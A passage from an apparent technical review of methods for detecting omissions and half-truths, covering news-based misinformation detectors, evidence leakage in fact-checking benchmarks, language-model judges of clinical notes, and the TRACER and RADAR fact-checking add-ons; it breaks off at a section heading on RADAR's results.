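Two systems from 2026, OmiGraph and Latent Causal Void, also compare a text with related coverage, but they label the text as a whole "real" or "fake". Both use a 2022 benchmark with English posts from Twitter and fact-checking websites, and Chinese posts from Weibo. Each language has an archive of news from the same period, with about 1,004,000 articles in English and 583,000 in Chinese.

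*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmiGraph. For each post, OmiGraph selects the most similar articles from the few days before publication, splits the post and articles into sentences, and connects the sentences in a network. For each link between a sentence in the post and one in an article, a language model judges whether the post omits something and, if so, why, with reasons such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". OmiGraph converts these answers into numbers, combines information from across the network, and gives the result to an ordinary misinformation detector as an extra input.

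Wang and colleagues added OmiGraph to nine existing detectors, and macro-F1 rose by 5.4 points on average across English and Chinese. With BERT as the detector, it rose from 0.711 to 0.753 in English and from 0.785 to 0.841 in Chinese. About half of the English gain disappeared when they removed the language model's answers and kept only the links.

The benchmark has no labels for omissions, so these gains do not show that OmiGraph finds them. In one of the paper's examples, a post claims that Chicago had an official policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph retrieved an article about the city suing the Trump administration over funding, and inferred that the post had left out the lawsuit to obscure the city's position. The lawsuit is relevant background, but the post's main fault is misdescribing the policy. The language model also has to infer a motive,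 which a text rarely reveals.

*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) records the missing fact itself, whereas OmiGraph records why the post might have left something out. The system retrieves three articles from the previous seven days and pairs each article with each sentence of the post. For each pair, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes a short phrase for a fact that is in the article but not in the sentence, or reports that there is none. These phrases become the links in the network. In the paper's opening example, a post describes a bloody crackdown on unarmed protesters, and the related coverage adds that only two police officers were on duty and that protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

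Li and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.786 in English and 0.887 in Chinese, 2.56 and 2.84 points above OmiGraph's best published results. In English, macro-F1 fell by 3.0 points when they removed the written facts and by 4.4 when they removed all retrieved articles, which supports the idea behind the system.

The comparison with OmiGraph is shakier. Li and colleagues copied OmiGraph's scores from its paper without running it, yet they report a paired significance test, which needs matching runs of both systems. Their Chinese macro-F1 (0.887) is higher than their accuracy (0.883), which is impossible with two classes. Another problem is in the OmiGraph paper, where the English result that Li and colleagues use as their baseline has exactly the same accuracy, per-class scores and standard deviations as another configuration. Both methods may well be useful, but someone should rerun the two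 systems side by side before relying on a difference of two or three points.

The English posts in this benchmark average 1.4 sentences. Almost any news article contains a fact that such a short post lacks, so a system that lists missing facts will nearly always find some. Neither system has a separate step for deciding whether a missing fact matters. The final classifier must learn this from the labels "real" and "fake", but someone explaining a half-truth to readers would need to know which missing fact led to the label "fake".

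Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model's memory could replace retrieved news. They asked the model to suggest what a post had left out, without showing it any articles. With BERT as the detector, macro-F1 in English was 0.734, or 0.742 when the prompt listed common types of omission. The score was 0.753 with retrieved news and 0.711 with no omission step, so memory alone provided between half and three-quarters of the gain. That is surprisingly good for a much simpler method. But the posts date from 2022 or earlier, and a later model may have been trained on the fact-checks that debunked them, which would not exist yet for a new claim.

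### Evidence that appears only after a fact-check

Systems that search for evidence can also benefit from work human fact-checkers have already done. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that automated fact-checking relies on evidence that often does not exist until a human fact-checker has written about the claim.

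Their main example is a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If this were true, news outlets would probably report it. Because it is false, nobody has a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production will not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Until the fact-checkers published their article, a search for documents that contradict the claim would have found nothing.

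To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 claims. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam websites or similar material. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted only 20 of the other 75. In 49 cases they first had to establish what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. In most of the rest they concluded that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim.

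Glockner and colleagues set two conditions for a realistic test. The evidence must be enough for a person to reach the verdict, and it must not be "leaked", meaning it must not contain information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. None of the ten data sets of real misinformation they surveyed met both conditions.

Glockner and colleagues then measured leakage in MultiFC, a large collection that pairs claims with search results. A program that searched for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. Removing fact-checking websites from the results would have left some leaks in place, because other sites repeat their findings. One claim was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, and the search results included a Pinterest post that called the story fake news. When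 the researchers read the evidence for 100 claims for which the program had found no leaks, they found leaks for 32 of them. Only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence that was not leaked.

Leakage inflated the scores. A BERT model trained on PolitiFact claims from MultiFC gave the right verdict for 59.3% of the test claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without. The two groups had different mixes of verdicts, but a further test comparing leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims confirmed the effect. The gap was smaller for Snopes claims, at 68.7% with leaked evidence and 57.2% without.

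Using an existing fact-check is sensible in practice, and Glockner and colleagues recommend it for claims that someone has already investigated. They object to using one in tests meant to measure how a system would handle a new claim.

Since then, the usual remedy has been a date limit. AVeriTeC's annotators could use only web pages published before the claim, and OmiGraph and Latent Causal Void retrieve only articles that predate the post. A date limit also solves the Pinterest problem, because it excludes pages that repeat a fact-check as well as the fact-check itself. But it does not remove what a model learned in training. The only full protection is to test a judge on claims newer than its training data, and such a test goes out of date with every new model.

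PolitiFact-Hidden also makes the judge's task easier, because a PolitiFact journalist had already found the missing facts and discarded most of what was irrelevant. A high score on this evidence shows that the judge can recognise a material omission when it is given the missing fact. In deployment, the judge would have to find that fact among ordinary search results. A later section covers tests of a system called RADAR with noisier evidence of this kind.

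The argument about missing evidence probably applies less strongly to half-truths than to fabrications. All the claims that Glockner and colleagues examined by hand were rated Mostly False or worse. No document contradicts an invented story about sharks, but the figures on labour force participation existed before the politician spoke about unemployment, and Senator Burr's other votes were on the public record before the advertisement about him. The difficulty with half-truths like these is knowing to look for the evidence. In exceptions such as the reclassified city budget, only a few officials may know the missing fact until a reporter asks.

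### Searching for what the claim does not mention

Ordinary search makes this difficulty worse because it ranks pages by how closely they match the query, so a search on the wording of a claim returns many pages that repeat the same point. *Uncovering the Bigger Picture* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a news search system, NEWSCOPE. It first retrieves articles on the topic in the usual way, then groups their sentences by meaning and reorders the results so that those near the top add something new. In the paper's experiments, NEWSCOPE's results were significantly more varied than those of strong existing methods and no less relevant.

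Working with sentences has an advantage over counting sources. As Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated and Diverse News Coverage*, note, news aggregators commonly try to avoid bias by drawing on a range of outlets. But in the Davos example, Reuters and Newsmax had published the same text. A system that counted outlets would see a centrist source and a right-leaning one in agreement, whereas a comparison of sentences would show that the second added nothing. (Deliberate duplication is also a way to manipulate a judge, as a later section explains.)

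Another approach is to write more varied queries. *OpenFC*, a fact-checking system from 2026, lets a language model search the open web and visit pages before it gives a verdict. The system instructs the model to use "diverse, non-redundant search queries". This discourages repetitive searches but leaves the model to decide which missing facts would matter.

*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a more systematic method. A language model writes a contrasting version of each claim, and the system searches Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) and Google for both versions. This should bring in pages that dispute the claim as well as pages that repeat it. But the contrasting version has to contradict the original, and in two of the paper's own examples it doesn't. The claim that 5% of perinatal deaths (around the time of birth) are due to low birth weight becomes the claim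 that 95% are not, which means the same thing. The claim "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" (an amino acid in the blood) becomes "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", and both could be true.

Even a perfect negation is of limited use against half-truths, because the facts they state are correct. For the unemployment claim, searching for "unemployment is not at a fifty-year low" would mostly return the official figures, which show that it is. The growth of part-time work doesn't contradict the claim, so the search isn't especially likely to return it.

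The search should start from the conclusion the text implies. If that conclusion is that the government's policies are working, useful queries would cover what kinds of jobs people are getting, whether more people are looking for work, and what else could have lowered the unemployment rate. For Alice, the implied conclusion is that she is popular, so the obvious query is who ran against her.

Searching for evidence against a conclusion can itself lead to cherry-picking. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) includes an experiment in which a language model writes passages refuting a claim for use in a fact-checking system. For an allegation of hospice fraud against a congressman, all three sample passages describe the claim as misleading or unfounded, and two of them say that it lacks concrete evidence. The prompt had asked for a refutation, so these statements are not evidence of whether the allegation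 is true. Such passages can help a search engine find real pages with similar content, but a judge should never receive them as evidence. The judge should also receive the results of searches for evidence supporting the conclusion, because seeing only the evidence against it would be one-sided too.

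## Checking for absent facts one at a time

A model judge can compare a 50 mg dose in a clinical note with the 5 mg dose in the transcript. But if the note leaves out the patient's allergy, every sentence in it may still be right. The judge can notice the gap only by picking out the allergy in the transcript as something the note needs, then searching the note for it. A judge given the question "is anything missing?" has to do this for every fact in the consultation at once, usually with room for only a short answer.

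### Why gaps are hard for language models

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find gaps under much easier conditions. In each of its 4,302 test items, a model receives a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed. It has to list the missing lines, which a simple program could do perfectly. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

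Three of the models also tried the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had inserted into poems and code changes. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw information from other positions in their input. The model can attend to an inserted line because it occupies a position, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something. With the markers, average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

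This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis and ran no significance tests. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. A judge can't use the markers anyway, because inserting them requires knowing where the gaps are.

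### Eight judges on the same notes

Judging clinical notes is harder, because a note paraphrases the conversation and properly leaves much of it out. Fox and colleagues tested eight judges on the paired notes described earlier. The judges covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also looks for missing information, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or averages eight answers.

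All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning step and a short limit on the answer, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the usual cost of such checks. The test covered 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 correct notes. (They left out five omission pairs from consultations that an earlier experiment had used.)

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
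|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
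| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was good at ranking a note with an added or altered statement below its correct version (0.79 to 0.94), but poor at doing so when the note had an omission (0.50 to 0.63). The best scored judge detected 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be chance. The two yes/no judges that looked for missing information caught about four in ten omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the correct notes.

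Moving the threshold for a flag would not have helped much, because the AUC for omissions was between 0.503 and 0.575. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen flawed note below a randomly chosen correct one, again counting ties as half. The best judge reached an AUC of 0.811 on MEDEC, a separate collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled incorrect statements, so its ability to spot wrong content extends beyond this benchmark.

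### What changes to the prompt achieved

Each of the three choices slightly improved paired discrimination on omissions. Asking about missing information added 0.052 on average, scoring instead of answering yes or no added 0.053, and asking eight times added 0.036. But asking about missing information raised both detection and false alarms, and scoring lowered both.

Fox and colleagues also edited the prompt of a judge that their company uses in production, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted the line, detection of omissions fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so the instruction improved the judge, though it still missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

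Fox and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, gives a second language model a description of the mistakes, and keeps that model's rewrites if they score better. In the most careful of three searches, they held back 47 consultations for a final test. The best rewrite of the whole-note judge scored 0.073 higher than the original in paired discrimination on the notes used to select it. On the held-back notes it scored only 0.004 higher, and its detection rate was lower (8.4% against the original's 13.0%, both with 6.4% false alarms).

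Changing the model made more difference. Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini-family model with the same prompts. Paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so both designs still did worse on omissions. But the better design detected 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%, so a whole-note judge can be of some use. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the model itself.

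### The enumerate-then-check procedure

Enumerate-then-check replaces the single open question with many small ones that each name a fact. In Fox and colleagues' full version, the steps are:

1. **Extract the facts.** A model reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence what goes on the list.
2. **Audit the list.** Another call removes facts that the transcript doesn't support, and duplicates. About 38 remain.
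3. **Grade severity.** The same call grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using the rubric described earlier.
4. **Check each fact.** The judge decides whether the note contains the fact fully, partly or not at all. The pipeline then takes a second look at any fact marked absent.
5. **Apply a decision rule.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

One consultation in the benchmark includes a positive Murphy's sign, meaning the patient feels pain when breathing in while the doctor presses below the right ribs. This suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The transcript establishes the finding twice, and the correct note records it twice, in the examination section and in the doctor's impression (the working diagnosis and the reasons for it).

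Extraction put Murphy's sign on the list, and the audit kept it because the transcript supports it. It counted as critical because a doctor who didn't know about it might manage the patient differently. Fox and colleagues then removed both mentions of it from a copy of the note. The best whole-note judge passed this copy because nothing in it was wrong. The pipeline searched for Murphy's sign, did not find it, and flagged the note, naming the missing finding. The person who receives the flag can check that one finding without rereading the whole transcript.

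### Turning a list of verdicts into a flag

A usable judge needs more than a list of facts. Fox and colleagues also built a deliberately naive version, modelled on a method in the open-source evaluation library RAGAS. It extracted about 62 facts from each transcript, without an audit or severity grades, and checked each one against the note. The share of facts it found in each note gave a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions, far above the 0.634 of the best whole-note judge. But it flagged every note that missed any of the facts, which included 98.7% of the correct notes.

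The two results are compatible. A flawed note usually covers fewer of the listed facts than its correct version, so comparing the two reveals the omission. But hardly any good note covers all 62 facts. If a good note had a 93% chance of containing each fact, independently of the others, it would have a 0.93⁶², or about 1%, chance of containing all 62, so the rule would flag about 99% of good notes.

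Setting a threshold on the share of facts covered works better but still poorly. With its audited lists, the full pipeline found an average of 95.3% of the facts in correct notes and 92.9% in flawed ones. One missing fact in 38 lowers the share by only 2.6 percentage points, whether that fact is an allergy or a minor symptom. On the held-back notes, a threshold with a 2.1% false-alarm rate caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

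*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of how researchers score medical answers, similarly argues that a safety-critical omission should cap the overall score, because good coverage of low-stakes items can otherwise hide it. The severity grades also reduce false alarms. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline flagged 35.7% of correct notes.

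Giving a separate verdict on each fact helps more than giving the judge a list of facts. On the held-back notes, a plain whole-note judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Giving it the pipeline's list and asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A simpler pipeline with a similar list and a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, although the 0.634 comes from a single run.

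### Two working versions

An earlier GEPA search had produced a single prompt with a similar procedure, in which the judge makes a mental inventory of the important facts in the transcript, looks for them in the note, and then checks the note's statements against the transcript. At first, the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of correct ones, which made the prompt useless. But the judge had been running without a reasoning step, so it couldn't make the inventory. When Fox and colleagues let it reason at length, it gave nearly all the correct notes exactly 10 out of 10, so they could flag any note that scored below 10.

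| | Pipeline with the rule about critical facts | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

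Both versions miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the benchmark, the pipeline would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other 900 notes. The single prompt would catch 37 and wrongly flag 56. The two versions catch partly different notes, so running both might be worthwhile, though Fox and colleagues have not tested a combined system.

The pipeline needs a second judge to look for invented statements, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any fact on the list. The single prompt handles both kinds of error, but its price advantage may be smaller than it looks. Its 36.9% detection rate for omissions comes from a majority vote over three runs, while $0.046 appears to be the price of one run. Single runs detected slightly more omissions (38.6% to 41.0%), with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

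The false-alarm rates are imprecise because the pipeline wrongly flagged only three of 112 notes and the single prompt only seven. The true rates could plausibly be as high as 7.6% for the pipeline and 12.3% for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues also chose both rules after seeing some of the results. The pipeline's rule held up on the pairs they had not used to devise it, where detection was slightly better (27.8%). But neither rule kept its low false-alarm rate on notes from commercial scribes, as a later section explains.

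### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In another copy of the gallbladder note, Fox and colleagues removed Murphy's sign from the examination section but left it in the doctor's impression. Neither the whole-note judge nor the pipeline flagged this copy. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes that still restated the removed fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate for correct notes. Excluding these 57 notes would raise detection to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

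The pipeline fails because its judge is instructed to look for the fact anywhere in the note, and the fact is there. The checking prompt that Fox and colleagues print, from the simpler version of the pipeline, even tells the judge to count a fact as present if it appears in an unexpected section.

A reader who checks only one section may still miss such a note. Across the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. Fox and colleagues propose checking each fact against the section where it belongs, so that a fact mentioned elsewhere would count as misplaced, but they have not tested this.

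### Objections to the clinical result

The pipeline and the procedure that produced the benchmark both start with a model that lists facts from the transcript, and Fox and colleagues used the same model for both lists. The pipeline might therefore do well because its lists resemble the benchmark's answer key.

The paper's best evidence against this objection is the naive version, which used different prompts and a different model to extract its facts. It reached a paired discrimination of 0.801 on the held-back notes, about the same as the simpler pipeline's 0.786. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on shared prompts or a shared model. But every method that lists transcript facts shares the benchmark's definition of an omission, which independent clinicians have not yet confirmed.

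Fox and colleagues also cite a review by Fox, a physician who had designed the study. Fox examined 10 notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict or whether anyone had edited the note. Fox sided with the pipeline on all 10. In six of the 10 cases, the pipeline had named the fact that the team had removed, so the review mainly confirmed that the fact was gone. The review covered only disagreements, so it also left out every omission that both judges missed.

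In a further check, however, Fox regraded 10 of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule, without seeing its grades, and called only one critical. After reconsidering them with more context he raised this to six, and he considered all 10 clinically material. A fact the pipeline flags is therefore probably worth recording, but it may not be critical.

The ban on reasoning put the whole-note judges at a disadvantage. With a large reasoning budget, the plain whole-note judge improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on the held-back notes, and to 0.699 when it also had the pipeline's fact list. The simpler pipeline still scored higher, at 0.786, with no reasoning in its checking step. Reasoning also improved the judges' scores on added or altered content, so a gap remained between the two kinds of error.

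When both prompts had the same reasoning budget, the single prompt's paired discrimination (0.669) was no better than the plain prompt's (0.670). Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also give correct notes 10 out of 10, which would allow a usable rule. The single prompt may work because it tells the judge to list facts, or only because the judge had room to reason, so it is weaker evidence for enumerate-then-check than the pipeline is.

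The study is a preprint, and its authors designed the pipeline it recommends. But their company's production judge was among those that did badly.

### Support and counter-evidence from other studies

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested three language models as judges of chatbot answers to patients' medical questions, using a three-point scale, a five-point rubric, and a checklist for each question. On 540 answers that clinicians had annotated for omissions, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56. The best AUC on a second collection was 0.66, although a language model had decided which of those answers met the clinicians' criteria. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of the answers.

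Better prompts mostly made the judges flag more. Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps raised one model's F1 from 0.07 to 0.61 on the second collection. AUC changed inconsistently, rising from 0.53 to 0.63 for that model but falling from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini on the same scale.

DeLucia and colleagues also found that when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, according to a language model that compared their explanations. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. Counting their shared verdict as a success would overstate what the judge had detected, and adding only the advice it flagged would leave the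 clinician's concern unaddressed.

These findings agree with Fox and colleagues about whole-text judges, but they also show that a checklist can fail. For each of the 540 annotated answers, the judge wrote its own list of what a good answer should contain and then checked each item. The AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, about the level of chance. With GPT-5 Mini, the checklist caught every incomplete answer, but its precision was 34%, the same as the share of answers that were incomplete, so it must have flagged nearly everything. The judge had no transcript to take the facts from, and the score weighted every item equally.

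Evidence from outside medicine suggests why the source of the list matters. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models judge proposed answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. On a task where the complete list was known, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 between the smallest and largest models of one family, and scores for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Even the largest model was worse at listing than the smallest was at judging. This supports giving a judge named facts to check. It also means that a list a model writes from memory will have gaps, and checking the listed facts can't reveal the missing ones.

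*OmitEHR* (2026) checks summaries of patient records for missing facts without asking a language model which facts matter. It learns from past summaries which kinds of sentences in a record clinicians tend to include, and flags sentences of those kinds that a new summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among those *OmitEHR* flagged, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline built entirely on language models. An omission counted if either clinician confirmed it, which is a lenient standard, and the averages don't show how many false alarms the clinicians had to read. Because the method learns from what clinicians wrote, it may also overlook facts they habitually leave out.

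## Deciding whether an omission makes a claim misleading

After a judge finds a missing fact, it must decide whether the fact matters. For a political claim, the fact matters if it undermines the conclusion the claim implies, as the growth of part-time work does for the unemployment claim.

Tang and colleagues built TRACER, an add-on to an existing fact-checking system, to decide whether an omission makes a claim misleading. It takes the system's verdict and written justification, and reconsiders the verdict in light of what the claim left out.

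### How TRACER tests an omission

One of the paper's examples is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, the system that splits a claim into smaller claims, labelled it true because utility costs had risen during Obama's presidency. TRACER re-examines such a verdict in six steps:

1. Sort the evidence. A small trained classifier marks each evidence sentence as presented (the claim already contains it) or hidden. Only the hidden sentences go further.
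2. Infer the implied conclusion. A version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for this task, reads the claim and the evidence and writes down what the claim leads readers to believe. Here, it was that Obama's economic policies were to blame for the higher bills.
3. List the assumptions. A model writes one to three yes-or-no questions that bear on the conclusion, then turns them into statements that must hold for the conclusion to follow. The paper does not list them for this claim, but an obvious one is that bills rose faster under Obama than under his predecessor.
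4. Negate each assumption. The model supposes that bills did not rise faster under Obama, and judges whether his policies are still as likely to be to blame. They are not, so the assumption matters.
5. Retrieve the critical hidden evidence. TRACER searches the hidden sentences for any that support or contradict an assumption that matters. It found that "Rates rose at a significantly faster pace under Bush than they did under Obama", and that the trends under the two presidents were broadly similar.
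6. Revise the verdict. A model reads this evidence with the original justification and chooses a new label. TRACER changed the verdict from true to half-true. If it had found no critical hidden evidence, the original verdict would have stood.

The fourth step is the test of materiality. Tang and colleagues write it in the notation of causal inference, which amounts to:

> ΔP = P(Z | do(Y = false)) − P(Z)

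Z is the implied conclusion and Y is an assumption. The "do" means that we set Y to false by supposition instead of observing that it is false. If ΔP is negative, the conclusion depends on the assumption. For "Alice has never lost an election", Z is that Alice is popular and Y is that she has faced opponents. If she has faced none, her record is no evidence of popularity, so ΔP is negative and the fact that she ran unopposed is critical. Her age would not be critical, because the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

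TRACER prompts the model to answer with one letter whether the probability of Z rises, falls or stays the same, rather than calculating these probabilities. The definition of critical hidden evidence requires a significant effect, but TRACER counts any fall, however small. This leaves the model to decide how large an effect must be.

The test also applies to the assumption, not the omitted fact. A hidden sentence that supports the assumption passes the fifth step as easily as one that contradicts it. If rates had risen faster under Obama than under Bush, TRACER could have retrieved that fact too, and it would have strengthened the claim. Only the last step can distinguish the two cases.

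### What TRACER adds to a fact-checking system

Tang and colleagues added TRACER to HiSS and to a model prompted to reason step by step, and tested both on the 2,000 test claims in PolitiFact-Hidden. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates for the 406 half-true claims.

| System | Half-true claims caught | Other claims wrongly labelled half-true | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
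|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 154 | 133 | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 271 | 219 | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 259 | 317 | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 322 | 342 | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2% |

Combined with HiSS, TRACER caught about 117 more half-truths but also added about 86 more wrong labels. This is an improvement, but nearly half of the claims that the combined system labels half-true have a different label in the test set.

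Adding TRACER to HiSS raised overall accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for always answering "false". The systems differ more in macro-F1, which is 28.6% for always answering "false", 59.4% for HiSS and 65.7% for HiSS with TRACER.

The rise in accuracy amounts to 72 more correct labels overall, but the combined system labelled 117 more half-truths correctly, so it must have labelled about 45 fewer true and false claims correctly. Tang and colleagues say that the gains do not come at the expense of the other classes, and F1 for both did rise slightly. F1 could still rise because fewer half-truths were mislabelled as true or false, which improved precision for those classes.

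The size of the gain also depends on the model that runs HiSS. The original test used GPT-3.5-turbo because Tang and colleagues had found that HiSS worked better with it than with GPT-4o-mini. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first paper, reports results for HiSS with GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy was lower (74.7%), but its half-true F1 was 51.2%, and TRACER raised this to 61.5%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 16. Every combination with TRACER reached a half-true F1 between 60% and 62%, including one that used LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The 16-point gain is therefore large partly because HiSS with GPT-3.5-turbo was especially poor at recognising half-truths.

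### Which steps matter

Tang and colleagues also added the steps to HiSS one at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Steps included | Half-true F1 | Macro-F1 | Average F1 for true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 44.4% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| With the implied conclusion | 50.9% | 64.7% | 71.6% |
| With assumptions as well | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| With the negation test as well (full TRACER) | 60.5% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

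Most of the improvement in macro-F1 comes from inferring the conclusion. With this step alone, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences related to the conclusion, without listing assumptions. Adding the assumptions raises half-true F1 by another 10 points but worsens results on the other two classes, because TRACER treats every assumption as important and labels too many claims half-true. The negation test removes many of these errors and lowers half-true F1 by less than a point.

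The full system scores only one point of macro-F1 higher than the version that stops at the implied conclusion. It is much better at half-truths but somewhat worse at the other two labels. It is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to find half-truths, but the shorter version might suit someone who needs all three labels to be right. These are single scores without error estimates, and the true class has only 93 claims, so small differences between the rows may not be real.

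### RADAR: a debate about the evidence

TRACER can find an omitted fact only if that fact appears in the evidence it receives. In these tests, the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles. Tang and colleagues designed a second system, RADAR, to work with search results, which may be irrelevant or incomplete.

In RADAR, one language model plays three roles, the Politician, the Scientist and the Judge, and all three see the same evidence. The Politician argues for the claim as persuasively as the evidence allows. The Scientist looks for missing context, weak support and selective framing. These two give opening statements, rebut each other and sum up. The Judge then labels the claim true, half-true or false and gives a reason. RADAR has no separate steps for the implied conclusion or its assumptions.

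The paper illustrates this with the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, but someone who reads the claim after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 may well think the sale was a response to the war. The Politician argued that the sale showed lasting support for Ukrainian children, and the Scientist objected that it had nothing to do with the war. The Judge rated the claim half-true. A single agent rated it true, as did the Judge in a version of the debate where an Advocate and a Critic argued fixed sides. The Critic had mentioned the date, but that Judge found the claim factually accurate.

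The instructions for RADAR's Judge include two criteria that have no bearing on whether an omission misleads: whether the claim aligns with "common sense and universal human values" and what the practical impact on families and communities would be.

### When the debate stops

A debate can have up to three rounds. After each one, the program reads two quantities from the model's output probabilities. The first is the stop margin:

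> s = p(STOP) − p(CONTINUE)

The other is the Judge's confidence c, the highest probability it gives to any of the three labels. The debate ends early only if s ≥ τₛ and c ≥ τᵥ, where τₛ and τᵥ are thresholds chosen on separate development claims.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the thresholds were 0.2 for s and 0.9 for c. Suppose that after one round the model gives a probability of 0.7 to stopping and 0.3 to continuing, so s is 0.4. If it also gives 0.5 to half-true, 0.4 to true and 0.1 to false, c is 0.5 and the debate continues because c is below its threshold. The second condition is meant to keep the system from settling such borderline claims too soon.

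The rule saved little text. With LLaMA3-8B, 846 of the 2,000 debates ended after one round, and the system generated about 15% less text than with three fixed rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, all but 107 debates ran to the end, and the system generated under 2% less text. Accuracy barely changed with either model.

### RADAR's results

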